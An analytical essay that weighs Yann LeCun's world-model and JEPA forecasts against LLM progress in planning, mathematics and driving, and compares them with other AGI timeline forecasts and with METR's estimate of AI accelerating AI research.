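No common test compares dogs with robot arms, but LeCun's example of clearing the dinner table gives a sense of how far robots still have to go. If V-JEPA 2 had to move ten cups with one attempt at each, its 80% success rate per cup would give it about an 11% chance of moving them all, assuming the failures were independent. At 18 actions per cup and 16 seconds of planning per action, it would spend 48 minutes on planning alone. Retries would raise the success rate and faster computers would shorten the planning, but someone would still have to photograph every intermediate goal, and the table would have to stay in view of a well-placed camera.

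As a sign of progress, LeCun said in July 2026 that AMI's video models can already spot impossible events, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeWorldModel does something similar, as its prediction error jumps when an object suddenly teleports. That is a useful sign that it has learned some physics, but detecting such events is a much more basic ability than those of a dog, which chooses its own goals, finds its way around unfamiliar houses and copes with a new carpet.

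The published results are consistent with LeCun's best case but do not make it likely. Since 2022, JEPAs have gone from a proposal to working controllers for short tasks, and the first hierarchical versions exist. Dog-level intelligence by 2030 would require much faster progress on robustness and long tasks than these papers show.

World models could also lead to human-level AI without JEPA, in which case LeCun would be right about world models but wrong about the architecture. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 world-model systems, most of which generate video or other observations, and classed only five as JEPAs. The selection favoured generative systems, so it understates JEPA's share of the field.

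### What LeCun said LLMs could not do

LeCun's claims about LLMs have been tested much harder, because he has sometimes named specific things they would not do. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. LLMs now answer such questions easily. Their success shows that a model can learn a physical fact that few people would bother to write down, but it does not prove that text was enough, since many of these models also trained on images.

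His March 2024 claim that LLMs "certainly can't plan" is more important, and later results count against it. AI agents built on LLMs now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they have to divide up the work, run the code and change course when something fails. They are still unreliable on demanding work. According to Anthropic's announcement, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026 on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the changes. But a system that cannot plan at all should not get close to that score.

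Mathematics provides stronger evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented the proof along with a version in Lean. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

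The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Quantum Insider reported that a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run.

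Proofs like these require choosing intermediate results that will be useful many steps later, which is planning in the ordinary sense. LeCun could reply that he means planning in the narrower sense of an explicit search over predicted results. His claim that LLMs can't plan would then be about how they work internally, and the proofs wouldn't refute it. But most people who heard the claim would have thought he meant that LLMs can't do tasks that require planning, which is false.

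### Symbols, cats and cars

LeCun answers that these successes are of the wrong kind. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, according to The Next Web, he said that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well but do not understand the physical world. He pointed out that there are no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He said that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat does. He made much the same argument in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results and two weeks before it published the local smoothing proof.

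The proofs do not refute this answer, because human-level AI by his definition must also handle the physical tasks that people do well. But the answer is narrower than his 2024 claim that LLMs could not plan, which he did not limit to the physical world.

Some of LeCun's examples of what is missing hold up better than others. Robot vacuum cleaners have been in homes for years, so by "domestic robots" he presumably means robots that can do general housework. Experiments with robot arms support him on that example. In 2025, a leading research model still had difficulty grasping a box, and in 2026, changing a colour could make a plan fail.

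LeCun's argument about cars is weaker. Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. By the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They are still not Level 5. That same month California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. They evidently still can't always handle an unusual road layout. LeCun's claim that there are "no Level 5 cars" is true as worded, but it gives a poor idea of how well machines already drive in the cities where they operate. The cars are also weak evidence about LLMs, since Waymo built them specifically to drive.

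### What counts as scaling an LLM

How to judge LeCun's claim that scaling LLMs won't produce human-level AI also depends on whether today's systems still count as scaled LLMs. Besides training them on internet text, developers train them on images, use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and connect them to tools such as web search and proof checkers.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to classify. It changes what the network learns from, but it fits the usual meaning of scaling because the network still writes one token at a time and more reinforcement learning mainly takes more computation. A model that learns to see through image tokens should still count as an LLM by LeCun's own account, since in July he described a language model as knowing the world through text "or through images turned into tokens".

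It is harder to say whether language models that use tools count for or against LeCun's forecast. He no longer calls a system a pure LLM once a second network rates its suggestions, and a proof checker does a similar job. The checker supplies no ideas, but it shows which attempts have failed, and the model might never find a long proof without it. On LeCun's reading, an agent that proves a theorem this way is evidence for search, which he has always favoured. His critics can answer that the LLM still produces every idea in the proof, and that nobody had to build a world model or a JEPA for the agent to succeed.

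LeCun's critics have the better case on mathematics and software. He called LLMs a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence, but a design that can prove famous conjectures when paired with a checker does not look like a dead end in those fields. His claim is easier to defend if "LLM" means only a model that predicts text and uses no tools, but then it no longer applies to what the leading laboratories are building. Excluding added components would also weaken the case for JEPA, since LeWAM owes much of its success to one that imitates recorded actions.

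Researchers have already begun to combine world models with language models. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combined system achieved the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests. A household robot built this way might use a JEPA to see and an LLM to decide what to do, and both sides could cite it as evidence for their view.

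## How the forecast compares with others

In LeCun's best case, AI reaches human-level or perhaps dog-level intelligence between 2030 and 2035. That is later than most AI company leaders expect and earlier than researchers typically predict. But these people are often predicting different things, so comparing the dates alone can mislead.

The researchers' answers come from two surveys. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences in late 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the spring 2026 answers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress mathematically,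 changed its forecast sharply on 10 November 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the change.

Among individuals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a date most recently, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded it in October. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave his in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Sam Altman gave his in a public announcement of OpenAI's research goals. Elon Musk gave his at Davos, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave his at Stanford. Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI, gave theirs in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

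| Forecaster | Date made | What they predict | When | Route assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | None |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050 | None |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | AI passes a long conversation test, exams and coding tests, and assembles a model car | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | None |
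| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Current AI automates AI research |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, which he defines as all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Scaling, perhaps with one or two breakthroughs |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI beats Nobel winners in most fields, working through a computer | Possibly 2027 or 2028, possibly much later | Scaling current methods |
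| Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a company goal) | Scaling current methods |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI is smarter than any person | End of 2026 or 2027 | Mainly scaling |
| Huang | March 2024 | AI does well on any test people take | About 2029 | None |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents can do an employee's job | About 2035 | LLM agents, after much more work |
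| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | New research, because current methods will stall |
| LeCun | December 2025 | Human or perhaps dog intelligence | 2030 to 2035 at best, 2045 or later with an obstacle | World models |

### How definitions change the dates

The LEAP question leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures Project and Amodei likewise describe AI that does its work through a computer.

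If an LLM agent in 2029 could do the work of the best accountants, lawyers and programmers, but no robot could clear a dinner table, the AI Futures Project and Amodei could each say that their milestone had arrived. LeCun could still say that human-level AI had not. If instead a robot in 2032 were as capable as a dog but could not do accounts, LeCun's best case, as he worded it, would be the only one of these forecasts to have come true.

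Karpathy said in his interview with Patel that AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task, and that people who now leave out physical work are making a large concession. The Metaculus definition includes some physical work, since it requires a robot to assemble a model car. That is closer to LeCun's dishwasher than anything in the LEAP definition, yet Metaculus users' median forecast was still 2031. That forecast is two years old, though, and one assembly task is far from everything people do with their hands.

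Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift the forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably has more to do with how people answer surveys than with AI. A ten-year difference between LeCun's forecast and a survey's therefore means little.

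The LEAP median also needs careful interpretation, because the panel's experts were predicting when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. The 2050 date assumes that this agreement comes before 2100. The experts answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but their views of AI had changed little in the previous nine months. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact on society by 2040, those who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06.

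80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. The earliest date LeCun gives for human-level AI has also moved closer, though he started from a later date than most.

### Similar dates by different routes

LeCun's best case overlaps with Karpathy's date, the early part of Sutskever's range and the Metaculus median. It begins about a year after Hassabis's range ends. His best case is close to these forecasts even though he thinks most of the industry is taking the wrong approach.

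Sutskever's forecast is the closest to LeCun's in both dates and route. He helped develop the GPT models at OpenAI, so he knows the case for scaling well, but he told Patel that current methods would go some way further and then stall. His range of five to twenty years is almost the same as the range between LeCun's two cases. He does not argue for JEPA, so he supports LeCun's claim that scaling language models will fall short much more than the claim that world models will succeed.

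Karpathy expects human-level AI at about the same date as LeCun's best case, but by a different route. He thinks LLM agents still lack important abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and that engineers can add them with about a decade of work. Hassabis's view is between the two. His laboratory builds both LLMs and world models, and he has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs.

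The AI Futures Project expects its milestones years before LeCun's best case begins, and its forecast has moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning that an AI company would by then rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November all the forecasters expected it in 2027.

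Lifland and colleagues reached this conclusion partly by extending several trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and partly by adjusting their main model, which gave a median of February 2027. The apparent agreement counts for less because the two methods are not independent. They say the biggest single reason for the change was one report on Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of their model in August had given less than a 4% chance to the speed of progress they now infer from that report. They deserve credit for saying so, but a model that was so far off in November may be wrong again.

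### What LeCun's dates imply as probabilities

Most of these forecasters give a probability or a single date. LeCun gives two cases without weights, though he calls an unforeseen obstacle very likely. This comparison assumes that his best case means arrival between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035, and that an obstacle means arrival at the end of 2045 or later. The weights in this table are the writer's, not LeCun's.

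| Chance of no obstacle | Chance of arrival by the end of 2035 | Median date | Median if every year from 2045 to 2065 is equally likely after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2045 or later | About 2053 |
| 30% | 30% | 2045 or later | About 2051 |
| 50% | 50% | End of 2035 | End of 2035 |

The chance by 2035 equals the weight on the first case, because every date in the second case is later. An even split doesn't fit well with "very likely", so 20% or 30% seems a fairer reading. His median would then be 2045 or later, although headlines usually quote his five to ten years. The dates in the last column are close to the LEAP median of 2050, but they are for a target that also includes physical work. On these assumptions, LeCun is a little more optimistic than the panel and far less optimistic than the company leaders.

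These figures may overstate the chance LeCun gives human-level AI, because some of the 20% or 30% may be for a machine that only matches a dog. They also assign no probability to the years from 2035 to 2045. LeCun surely doesn't believe that a small obstacle would cause a delay of exactly ten years, and giving those years some probability would bring the median somewhat closer.

### Whether AI could speed up the search

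LeCun could be right that scaled LLMs won't reach human-level AI and still be wrong about how long the alternative will take. If LLMs make AI researchers much faster, they could help find the new architecture he thinks is missing, which is a serious challenge to his dates.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

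Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, a combined score from many AI tests, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

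The finding is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

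A rough calculation shows how far this kind of help could bring LeCun's dates forward, if they don't already allow for it. It assumes that from December 2026 AI makes the remaining work 1.7 times as fast, and that the speed doesn't rise after that. In the last column, only half the work gets faster, for example because the rest consists of experiments on real robots.

| LeCun's case | His date | All the work speeds up | Half the work speeds up |
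|---|---|---|---|
| Best case, earliest | End of 2030 | Spring 2029 | Early 2030 |
| Best case, latest | End of 2035 | Spring 2032 | Early 2034 |
| Obstacle, earliest | End of 2045 | Early 2038 | Early 2042 |

The obstacle case changes most because it has the most work left to speed up. If the acceleration grows as AI improves, the dates would be even earlier. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

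The speed-up at Anthropic is far from certain to carry over to world models, though. METR measured progress in improving an existing kind of model on tasks with clear answers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". Finding a new architecture takes judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and LeCun's obstacle is by definition one that nobody has yet specified.

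On the other hand, some research on JEPAs suits AI agents well. The smaller models train in hours on one graphics processor, and a simulator can score their plans automatically. An agent could test many changes to the training method overnight and keep those that help a simulated robot push a block when the background colour changes. Tests on real robots would still take time, because a robot arm cannot move a thousand times faster than it does now.

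LeCun does not appear to have responded publicly to METR's report. Others who expect research to remain difficult have given more specific reasons. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research progress, and that progress produces better models. He thinks the second step could fail because additional researchers, human or artificial, may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and some new methods may work only in very large models.

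Davidson accepts that the speed-up so far rules out the strongest version of this objection, because extra labour has already helped without much extra compute. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he calls an "intelligence explosion" "far from inevitable". In such an explosion, progress would keep accelerating after that automation until it reached superintelligence. Months before METR's report, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI does help to improve AI but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

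Both sides also have money at stake. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in its share offering when METR's report appeared. LeCun's company has raised over a billion dollars to pursue world models instead.
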